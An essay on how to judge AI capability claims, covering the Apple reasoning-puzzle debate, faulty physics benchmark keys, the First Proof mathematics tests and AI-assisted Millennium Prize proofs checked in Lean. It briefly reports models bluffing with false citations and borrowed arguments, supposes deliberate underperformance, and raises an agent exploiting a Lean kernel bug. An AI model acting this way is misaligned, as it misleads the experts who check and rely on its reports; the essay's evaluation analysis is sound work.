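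The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Lawsen credited to the AI model Claude Opus. His most damaging objection was that the models had received zeros for not solving River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. He also noted that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a valid one, even though the grading program accepted any valid solution.

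Lawsen also argued that the models failed at the Tower of Hanoi because the answers were long, rather than because the reasoning was hard. He asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran few trials. The next table uses his estimate of 10 tokens per move. Its last column shows how often a solver would finish without a mistake if it got each move right 99.9% of the time.

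| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed to list them | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0% |

Apple allowed Claude and DeepSeek 64,000 tokens, so a list of moves for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi could not have fit. Willison, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, also thought the models were running out of tokens. But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the list is short. Lawsen conceded this and suggested that the models were choosing to stop early, since some had written that they would cut the list short.

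In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the largest Towers of Hanoi, but defended the rest. In Towers of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, which is hard to explain as an attempt to save space. Most of the models failed River Crossing with three pairs, which is solvable. Shojaee and colleagues also rejected the suggestion that models should be allowed to write programs, comparing it to a student in a calculus exam complaining that software could do the integrals.

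Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then tested the objections in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, but it still began to fail at around eight disks. On River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles. The model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The objection about impossible puzzles was therefore correct and important, but output length explained only part of the failures.

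### Reasoning or execution

Even if the models really were failing, that wouldn't show that they couldn't reason. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed for a long task, so that they only had to carry it out. The models still made mistakes, and they were more likely to make one when their context included their earlier mistakes. Reasoning before each answer reduced this effect and let models complete much longer tasks. The paper attributes failures on lengthened simple tasks to poor execution rather than an inability to reason.

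A sudden collapse in accuracy isn't enough to tell whether a model is following an algorithm or matching patterns. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* that accuracy would decline gradually if models were following an algorithm and abruptly if they were matching patterns. But the solver in the table follows the same algorithm at every size, and its success rate drops from 97% to 2% between five and twelve disks because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of chances to make a mistake.

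The actual collapse was steeper than in the table. A solver that finished five disks 95% of the time, with a constant error rate, should finish eight disks about 66% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 managed 18.2%. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve a failure of reasoning. They suppose that a model follows a sound procedure, but that attention, the mechanism it uses to draw on earlier tokens, is slightly inaccurate. These inaccuracies add up over a long task, and the model writes a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, one for the amount of noise ($r$) and one for the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. If there are two such directions, the chance of a perfect answer on a task of length $c$ is

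$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

If we take the number of moves as the length and choose $r$ so that the model finishes five disks 95% of the time, the formula predicts that the model will finish eight disks only 4% of the time. So errors that build up in this way can produce a collapse even steeper than DeepSeek-R1's. Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on eight kinds of task with about 200,000 prompts. It usually fit well, but it deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one.

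Later systems have solved much larger puzzles. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system built on language models that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. This shows what models can do with a harness designed for the task, whereas Apple tested models without one. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro could solve Blocks World problems, and that Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote more reasoning as the plans got longer. But Utsho and colleagues found sharp drops in accuracy on nine puzzles in models including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro. Google and OpenAI have released stronger models since.

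Apple's experiments showed that the reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a few hundred simple steps without tools, which mattered to anyone planning to use them that way. The experiments were much weaker evidence that the models couldn't work out how to solve the puzzles, because the models could write programs that solved them. Whether listing every move is an auxiliary demand depends on the claim. It is the ability itself if the claim is that a model can follow a long procedure by hand, but mostly an obstacle if the claim is that the model can solve problems.

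### Right answers marked wrong

Sometimes a model is marked wrong only because the examiner made a mistake. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading specialist about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could use the web and run code, solved 49 of them. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answer was found to be right in each of these cases.

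Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review 308 apparent errors by models on six physics benchmarks. The physicists attributed 194 to faulty questions or answer keys and 95 to faulty grading, which left 19 real mistakes by the models. One grading program gave no credit for the answer $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key said $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is equal. One question asked for an energy without specifying which of two conventions to use, although the resulting answers differed by a factor of four.

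After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the HLE-Physics benchmark and from 32.3% to 87.5% on CritPt. On HLE-Physics and three other benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that Sol had failed on every attempt, so they could not find wrong answers that had been given credit. They then removed the questions they judged faulty, which cut HLE-Physics from 202 questions to 116. Sol averaged about 96 right answers before the cut and 91 after it, so its score rose only because there were fewer questions. Removing the 86 questions was fair if they were really faulty, but the new score doesn't show how Sol would do on corrected versions of them.

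The evidence from CritPt is stronger, because the physicists repaired most of the faulty questions they found instead of removing them. They also worked out their own answers, since they didn't have the official ones. Sol scored 82.6% against those answers on the 56 questions they reviewed, before they changed any wording. Most of the original gap therefore seems to have come from the benchmark's scoring.

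Marking errors matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the answers in an answer key are wrong. If a model answers half the questions correctly, only about 5% of the answers marked wrong will really be right. If it answers 98% correctly, about 70% of the answers marked wrong will really be right. A critic who cites the few remaining failures of a very good model should check the answer key first.

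### What makes a failure informative

A failure is better evidence that an ability is missing when the tester has removed other likely causes of failure. Models and people should get the same instructions and practice, as in Lampinen's experiment. The tester should try several prompts and allow plenty of computation. On one problem in Chandra and colleagues' collection, Claude Opus 5.5 repeatedly hit its output limit and produced no valid answer, but it solved the problem in another run without web search. If the claim is about current models, the tester should use a current model, since old failures go out of date quickly.

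Failure on a test is much stronger evidence that the ability is missing if someone else passes the same test. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed 23 of the 50 physics problems with web access, using the same harness in which GPT-6 Astra failed one. Faulty questions, a faulty key or a bad harness can't easily explain the 22 failures on problems that Astra solved, so those failures are good evidence that DeepSeek's model was worse at these problems. Failure on the remaining problem, which asked for an equation that would produce a curve in a picture, is weaker evidence because no model solved it and the intended solution relied partly on a loose reading of the question. Checking whether anyone else could pass would also have exposed Apple's impossible puzzles.

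The pattern of errors can show what is missing. Ansari and colleagues looked at 45 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol still got wrong in at least three of four attempts after the corrections. In one, a projectile explodes and Sol has to work out where the pieces land. In all four attempts, Sol used a rule about the pieces' center of mass that requires their positions at a single moment, although the pieces could land at different times. Four identical mistakes are hard to explain by chance, and they suggest that Sol sometimes fails to check whether a rule applies. A tester could write new questions to see whether Sol makes the same mistake elsewhere.

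Several failures can also have a single cause. GLM 5.3 did better on the physics problems without web search than with it, by 26 to 21, but it would be strange if search had made the model worse at physics. Chandra and colleagues traced the difference largely to a group of linked problems, where the model made one sign error early and carried it through the rest. *LEAD* (2026), a paper about long puzzles, has models write down each move and the resulting position, so researchers can tell whether a model chose a bad move or made a good one and then lost track of the pieces.

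Millière and Rathkopf's criteria for an auxiliary demand make it harder to excuse every failure by blaming the prompt, the token limit or the test, and then something else when that is fixed. The obstacle must actually lower performance, and it must be separate from the ability in question. Anyone who blames an obstacle is therefore predicting that the score will rise when the tester removes it. Lampinen removed one and the score rose. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed another, the need for long answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at around eight disks. Anyone who still wanted to defend the model needed a different explanation and some evidence for it.

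Some excuses for failure are harder to test in this way. A model might fail on purpose, which matters most when the ability would be dangerous. Failed attempts also can't rule out prompts that nobody has tried. But a defender who says only that some unknown prompt might work gives us no more reason to believe them than a critic who says only that a model might have used some unknown shortcut.

Even a valid excuse for failing a test narrows the claim about what the model can do. If a model solves the Tower of Hanoi only by writing a program, its developer can say that it solves the puzzle with a code interpreter, but not that it would follow a 255-step checklist without one.

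## How should a demonstration be designed?

It is easier to rule out a rival explanation before a test than to argue about it afterwards. The First Proof project, whose unpublished questions OpenAI first attempted with human prompting, is a good example. Its organizers ran three batches of problems in 2026 and changed the rules as they went. After the first batch, it was hard to say how well any AI system had done, but by the end of the third, the organizers could report that one system had solved nine out of ten problems without human input, for $1,888.

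### The first batch

In February 2026, a group of mathematicians posted *First Proof*, a paper with ten questions from their own research. They had an unpublished proof of at most five pages for each question. Anyone could try the questions with any AI system for a week before the group released its proofs. In the paper, the group asked readers not to treat the list as a benchmark yet.

The organizers didn't enforce any rules about human help or grade the answers. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organizers found some solutions nearly impossible to check, and it was sometimes hard to tell how much a mathematician had guided the AI. In a statement quoted in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, OpenAI said that it had run its model with "limited human supervision" and had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful earlier. Outsiders couldn't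 tell whether such a hint had only saved the model some time or had been the key to the proof.

### Choosing the problems

The second batch ran from March to June. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) again asked mathematicians for problems they had solved but not published, this time with proofs of up to eight pages. The solutions had never been online, so a system couldn't have memorized them. An expert also checked each human solution, since an error there could cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

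This method limits the test to statements that someone already knows how to settle in a few pages. Four of the ten problems also told the systems what to prove. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, but they proposed no concrete way to test it.

Before the test, each contributor also had to put on record a statement of how new the argument was, how the proof worked and how hard the problem was. Richard Schwartz's problem was a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that he had worked on, off and on, for about four years. He wrote that a good graduate student who knew his published proof could probably solve the variant fairly quickly, and that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his proof. Without his statement, a developer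 could have advertised this as solving a problem that takes an expert years, and a critic could have called the problem trivial after seeing the answer.

The statements also showed that the time a problem takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had put four to five months of serious effort into problem 6, and two systems proved it essentially flawlessly. Larry Guth had spent a third of his working time on problem 4 for about two weeks, and every system failed on it.

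Contributors had to agree not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September. This reduced the chance that someone with a financial interest would leak a problem or choose one to suit a particular system, but it also excluded mathematicians unwilling to give up such work. The project itself accepts unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, though it doesn't use them to pay its editors or directors.

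In April, the contributors tried their problems on several public models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, to identify and discard problems with a routine solution or a close match in the literature. Solving one of those would show little more than a good search. The contributors used a service with zero data retention so that the companies would not keep the questions. None of the models solved any of the ten problems included in the test.

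Screening of this kind can make AI look worse than it is, because it removes the problems that are easiest for models. Here the effect was probably small, since the organizers discarded only two problems at this stage. If they had kept both and the best system had solved both, its score would have been 8 out of 12 (67%) instead of 6 out of 10 (60%). But the screening may have been unfair to one of the four systems they later tested. That system relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had already failed on all ten problems during screening, although with a limit of only 30 minutes. The other three relied on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which the organizers couldn't use for screening because it wasn't available with zero data retention.

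### Running the systems

The organizers ran every system on servers they controlled. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return its answers, with no further interaction. The organizers then published the answers, costs, logs and code, but not the underlying models. A developer therefore couldn't help its system during the test, run it many times and submit the best result, or hide its failures.

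The organizers accepted only systems built on models that the public could use by May 28. This rule lets other people repeat the test, but it kept out some of the strongest systems. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, lists Google's Aletheia, which is designed for mathematics, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos among those excluded. Harvard FAS reports that the organizers also turned down offers to test companies' most advanced internal models. The failures in the second batch are therefore evidence about four public systems in late May, and much weaker evidence about the best AI of the time.

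Because each system was allowed only one run, a technical fault could also make it fail a problem. ProofCouncil, a harness built by a team from ETH Zurich, Aarhus University and elsewhere, returned nothing on problem 6 because of repeated errors from OpenAI's servers. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed that problem, but its answer came from a separate retry. Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved it too. ProofCouncil officially received six passes, while Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, put the best system at "six or seven".

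A single run also can't show how much a system's results vary. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the others none. Further attempts with larger budgets and different settings raised Astra's total to five. Two of the additional solutions came in one attempt out of three, so a single run could easily have missed them. On *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of 398 research-level problems in theoretical computer science, GPT-5.5 solved 42 in one run and 66 in at least one of five runs.

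### Grading the answers

About 30 mathematicians graded the second batch, most of them at a two-day meeting at Harvard. The editors replaced the systems' names with those of animals, such as Ocelot and Badger, so a referee couldn't favor a well-known company or a colleague's project. Two or three specialists read each solution and recommended one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The top two counted as passes. An error called for only minor revisions if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone checking the correction.

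The grading was blind, but the referees' comments show they knew that all the solutions came from AI. Blinding could therefore prevent favoritism between systems but not a general prejudice for or against AI. Including some proofs written by people would have tested for that prejudice, though it would have meant more work for the referees.

Expert referees are expensive, but the second batch shows why omitting them would have been risky. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to problem 4 relied on a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Guth. The paper doesn't contain that theorem, which was essentially the statement the model had been asked to prove. A language model acting as referee might not have caught such errors. In ProofCouncil, GPT-5.5 Pro writes a proof and a separate instance of the same model criticizes it. Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) report in *ProofCouncil* that the critic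 accepted a solution to problem 8 that the referees rejected. It also rejected every version of a solution to problem 3 that the referees passed.

### Results of the second batch

| System | Main model | Passed | Essentially flawless | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | no harness | 5 | 2 | $117 |
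| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | $1,014 (estimated) |

Seven of the ten problems were each solved by at least one system. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey whose authors include developers of the UCLA system, points out that no single system scored 70%. Getting all seven solutions would have required running more than one system and having an expert identify the correct answers.

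ProofCouncil cost about 27 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone and passed one more problem, or two more excluding the problem on which it crashed. Software faults may partly explain Momus's low score, since its developers found signs that timeouts had corrupted at least four calls to the model.

All four systems failed problem 4, though in different ways. ProofCouncil made some progress and reported that it hadn't proved the result. The UCLA system proved a weaker theorem, and Momus's answer had two false inequalities on its first page. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems weren't necessarily harder than the others but tended to be further from anything in the literature.

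The referees often complained that solutions explained the routine steps in great detail and hurried over the hardest ones, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". They also found many missing or false citations. Two of the three passing solutions to Schwartz's problem reused his arguments and even his labels without citing his paper, which would have counted as plagiarism in a human submission. Both passed anyway, because the organizers had told referees not to mark a correct proof below "minor revisions" for bad writing or citations. A pass therefore means that the mathematics was right or easy to fix, not that a journal would have accepted the paper.

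The organizers of the test described in Castelvecchi's article chose only problems that people had already solved, so people were bound to score ten out of ten. The test wasn't designed to compare humans with AI, although the article's headline said that humans had outperformed AI. A fair comparison would give the same problems to mathematicians who hadn't seen them, with a similar time limit.

### The third batch

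First Proof tested five systems in early October on problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. Thirty experts met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade the anonymized answers. They now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a badly written proof could get full marks for correctness. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), the scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution passed if its average correctness score was at least 0.5.

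Under the new rule, a wrong proof could score below zero, while a blank or an admitted partial result scored zero. Under the old rules, a system lost no points for bluffing, even though an expert then had to spend hours finding the mistake. The new rule penalizes bluffing, but it also hides some of what a system can do. Siege, a harness from Anthropic, submitted answers to only five of the ten problems and got three right. Nobody knows how many of the other five it would have solved if it had tried.

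| System | Main model | Passed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 55% to nearly 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | no harness | 7 | 35% to 93% |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 12% to 74% |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | 0% to 31% |

At least one system passed each of the ten problems. First Proof (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra cost $36 in total and ProofCouncil $1,888, both less than their counterparts in the second batch. Citations had improved, but the referees found them adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's answers had a negative average score for exposition.

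First Proof also concluded that open-weight systems, whose models anyone can download, are far behind. It had tested one, Humanize, and every answer had major errors. With one entrant, it's impossible to tell how much of the failure was due to the model and how much to the harness. A harness may not help much, since MerLean passed fewer problems than the model it was built on. The conditions also differed, because ProofCouncil, MerLean and GPT-6 Astra ran with web search on. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

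Publishing the solutions lets anyone check the grading, but each batch can then serve as an unseen test only once. *Continual Graph Memory* reports running its own system on the third batch and using a language model to compare the results with the published answers. The paper acknowledges that this checks only whether the final statements match and is not a review of the proofs. Such a score shouldn't appear beside the referees' scores as if it meant the same thing.

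### What ten problems can establish

The confidence intervals in the table show how uncertain a score is when it comes from only ten problems. Suppose a system has a fixed chance $p$ of passing each problem, and that the problems are independent. The low end of GPT-6 Astra's interval is the value of $p$ at which it would pass seven or more problems only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=7}^{10} \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k} = 0.025$$

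This gives a low end for $p$ of about 35%. The high end is about 93%, at which the model would pass seven or fewer only 2.5% of the time. So the result is compatible with a model that solves just over a third of such problems and with one that solves almost all of them.

Ten problems can reveal a large difference between two systems but not a small one. ProofCouncil passed nine problems and Humanize passed none. If the two were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that passed each of those nine problems, and ProofCouncil would be the one every time in about one test in 512. ProofCouncil's two-problem lead over GPT-6 Astra is much less certain. Even if ProofCouncil passed every problem Astra passed and two more, it would get both extra problems by luck a quarter of the time if the systems were equally good.

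The same caution applies to progress between batches. First Proof reported that OpenAI's model had improved from five problems to seven. If two models could each solve 60% of such problems and took separate ten-problem tests, their scores would differ by two or more about half the time. The third batch also used different problems and a new scoring system, so *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two batches. Other evidence makes it likely that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.5 Pro, but these two scores add little to that evidence.

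A confidence interval also accounts only for chance in which problems came up, and it assumes that they are typical of some larger group. Before the second batch, Schmitt and colleagues tried ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from researchers. It had completely solved five of the 21 on which they received feedback, or 24%, compared with 60% at First Proof. The difference could be partly chance, and the team was still improving the system. But an open problem may also have no short proof, so neither percentage is the system's success rate in research mathematics as a whole.

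With 70 passes out of 100, the interval would narrow to between 60% and 79%, but the organizers would need ten times as much of the referees' time. Other researchers have used computers to grade larger tests. *FrontierMath Erdős* requires proofs in Lean, so it works only for statements that somebody has translated correctly into Lean. *TCSAlgBench* has language models judge the proofs, and when its creators changed the judge, GPT-5.5's total over five runs fell from 66 to 60. For now, it would be very expensive to have expert referees check every proof in a large test of research mathematics.

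### What a capability report should state

Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture in which Terence Tao listed four common weaknesses in the evidence about AI and mathematics. Developers announce successes but not failures, often don't disclose costs, leave the extent of human help unclear, and may have chosen problems whose solutions were partly in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that different models rarely attempt the same problems. A developer could avoid most of these weaknesses by reporting the following, illustrated here with GPT-6 Astra's result in October:

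- the claim, in a form the test could support, such as "GPT-6 Astra can prove most research-level statements that have a human proof of at most 12 pages"
- the system, including its settings and tools (maximum reasoning effort, with web search and no harness)
- the elicitation, including the prompt and the budget (one published prompt, one call per problem and $36 in total)
- the number of problems and attempts, including failures and crashes (ten problems, with one attempt at each)
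- any human help, both during the test and in preparing for it (none during the test)
- the comparison group (four other AI systems, but no people working under the same conditions)
- the uncertainty (7 out of 10, with an interval of 35% to 93%, which is too wide to establish "most")
- the result that would have counted against the claim, named before the test (for example, a score of 0 or 1, which a model able to solve at least half of such problems would get no more than about 1% of the time)

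## When an AI system solves an open problem, what has been shown about the system?

First Proof used only problems that somebody had already solved, so that experts could judge the answers. Between September and November 2026, AI systems helped solve two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Evaluating a result like this means checking whether the proof is correct and how much of the work the AI system did. A computer can now often check the proof within days. Determining the system's contribution requires records of prompts, attempts and human decisions, which are usually incomplete.

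### How a computer checks a proof

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 that tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean code that he had found with the company's model Claude. There was no paper to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

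A Lean proof consists of a statement, written as code, and the steps that are supposed to prove it. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows. But "the proof is checked in Lean" can mean less than it seems to. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained why in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), posted on his blog Xena eight days before Alpöge's announcement. He listed four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities published the day after the announcement, answered all four for Alpöge's proof.

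A proof checked in Lean settles an open problem only if the Lean statement matches the informal one. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ when $n$ is at least 3. It looks right but is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Nobody could prove that version, but a different mistake might make a statement trivially true, and Lean would then accept a worthless proof. An expert can spot a mistake in two lines of code much more easily than in thousands, and the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to check because experts had already vetted a version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

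The code has to compile, which means Lean must process all of it without errors. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he made no claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof within a day.

Lean code can prove a theorem that only resembles the intended one, for instance by changing a definition. The Lean community wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

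**Does it exploit a bug in Lean?** Programmers found several bugs in Lean's kernel in 2026, partly because AI models had become good at finding them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though he had never seen one do so without being asked. The remedy is to run the proof through several checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. The Riemann proof passed Lean's own kernel and independent checkers written in different programming languages. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

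*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports another check on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and an independent kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations the results depend on. The check also covered a more general version of the hypothesis. The theorem is therefore proved, even though nobody has read the whole proof.

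The same tools work on human proofs. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that about ninety people and their coding agents put the draft into Lean and found that the argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

### When a written proof comes with the code

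The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on September 8 that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force, so this counts as a solution. The proof came with Lean code as well as the paper.

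A paper's proof can be wrong even if the Lean code written from it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least $-1$. The proof factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong (at $x = 0$ it gives $-1$ instead of 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, so Lean accepted a valid proof that differed from the one the model was given.

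Bastounis and colleagues found two mismatches of this kind in the Navier–Stokes work. In the paper, controlling $m$ derivatives of a certain function requires $m + 4$ derivatives of another, but the Lean code uses $m + 5$ and so proves something weaker. The code also proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, by a different argument. They argue that an AI producing Lean code usually keeps revising until Lean accepts something, and that nothing in that process checks whether the code still follows the paper. They don't claim that the paper is wrong.

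They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns all possible texts, and people can still compare one paper with one piece of code. GPT-6 Astra found each mismatch in under four minutes when pointed to the right part of the paper. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to make similar comparisons for Anthropic's proof. He found no mathematical errors, but some intermediate results differed from those in the published papers.

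OpenAI's internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean. Where the Lean argument departs from the paper, Astra may have supplied some of the mathematics, so the Lean check certifies the work of both models. To establish that the internal model can write a correct paper of more than 120 pages, referees need to read the paper.

Readers also have to check whether the Lean code covers a paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 more papers in October. According to Buzzard, about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but for around 38 of these the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. Because of a sign error, OpenAI later retracted three papers that had no Lean code.

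### How much the people did

Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude over several months. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his letter about it in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says he had planned to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and that he guided Claude to the right version of that setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, the proof repeats a construction many times, and Claude worked out how many repetitions it needed. Alpöge expected the answer to astonish other mathematicians.

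We know that Claude can prove the Riemann hypothesis with guidance from an expert in the field, but not whether it could have done so from the problem statement alone. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude failed to prove the hypothesis when asked, though it found a related new result. This suggests Alpöge's guidance mattered, but Claude may also have improved since then, and one failed attempt is weak evidence. A better test would give the same version of Claude only the problem statement, many times, without access to anything published since Alpöge's announcement.

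OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort used far more computing, and its staff mostly decided where to spend it. They gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. About 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also switched to a newer version of the model partway through. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's most useful insights and share them with the others. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and received this kind of guidance. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

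OpenAI says the follow-up prompts relied on ideas the agents had already produced, so the agents may have done all of the new mathematics. But somebody had to notice which problem looked promising and decide which ideas to share. First Proof's rule against any interaction during a test would have excluded this kind of help.

The October results involved the least guidance. OpenAI said that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). That is much better evidence that a model can do research mathematics alone, but a single prompt can still contain a good hint. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*).

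### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

About 12 hours before OpenAI's September announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Alpöge had solved several closely related problems using AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Their main result was that the Euler equations can also produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about the pair's progress and then used their method to work on the full problem, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that he also asked whether private material the pair had put into Codex could have contributed. He and OpenAI also disagree about how its staff treated the pair, but that has no bearing on what the system can do.

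OpenAI agrees that a rumor prompted its effort. It says it heard on September 1 that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and later realized the rumor was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before they published it, and acknowledges that they were the first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force. It says its own Euler proof is of a different result, with no outside force. But it can't rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this is unlikely.

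Comparing the methods doesn't settle the matter. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, while OpenAI says that the proofs differ significantly. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both teams relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already shown how to produce infinite speeds in the Euler equations with a rougher force. Because they started from the same research, the two teams could easily have arrived at closely similar proofs independently.

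Different records would settle different parts of the dispute:

- Dated copies of every prompt, including those that Codex wrote, would show whether OpenAI's staff steered the agents toward the pair's approach. OpenAI says that it offered to let the pair see its prompts.
- Logs of the agents' searches and messages would show what they had read. OpenAI gave them a stored copy of the internet, so its date and contents matter too.
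- Training records would show whether the model had learned from anything derived from the pair's Codex sessions. The dates can't rule this out, because OpenAI began training the model on August 28 and the pair had a Lean-checked Euler proof by August 22. An outside auditor could examine the records without publishing anyone's private data.

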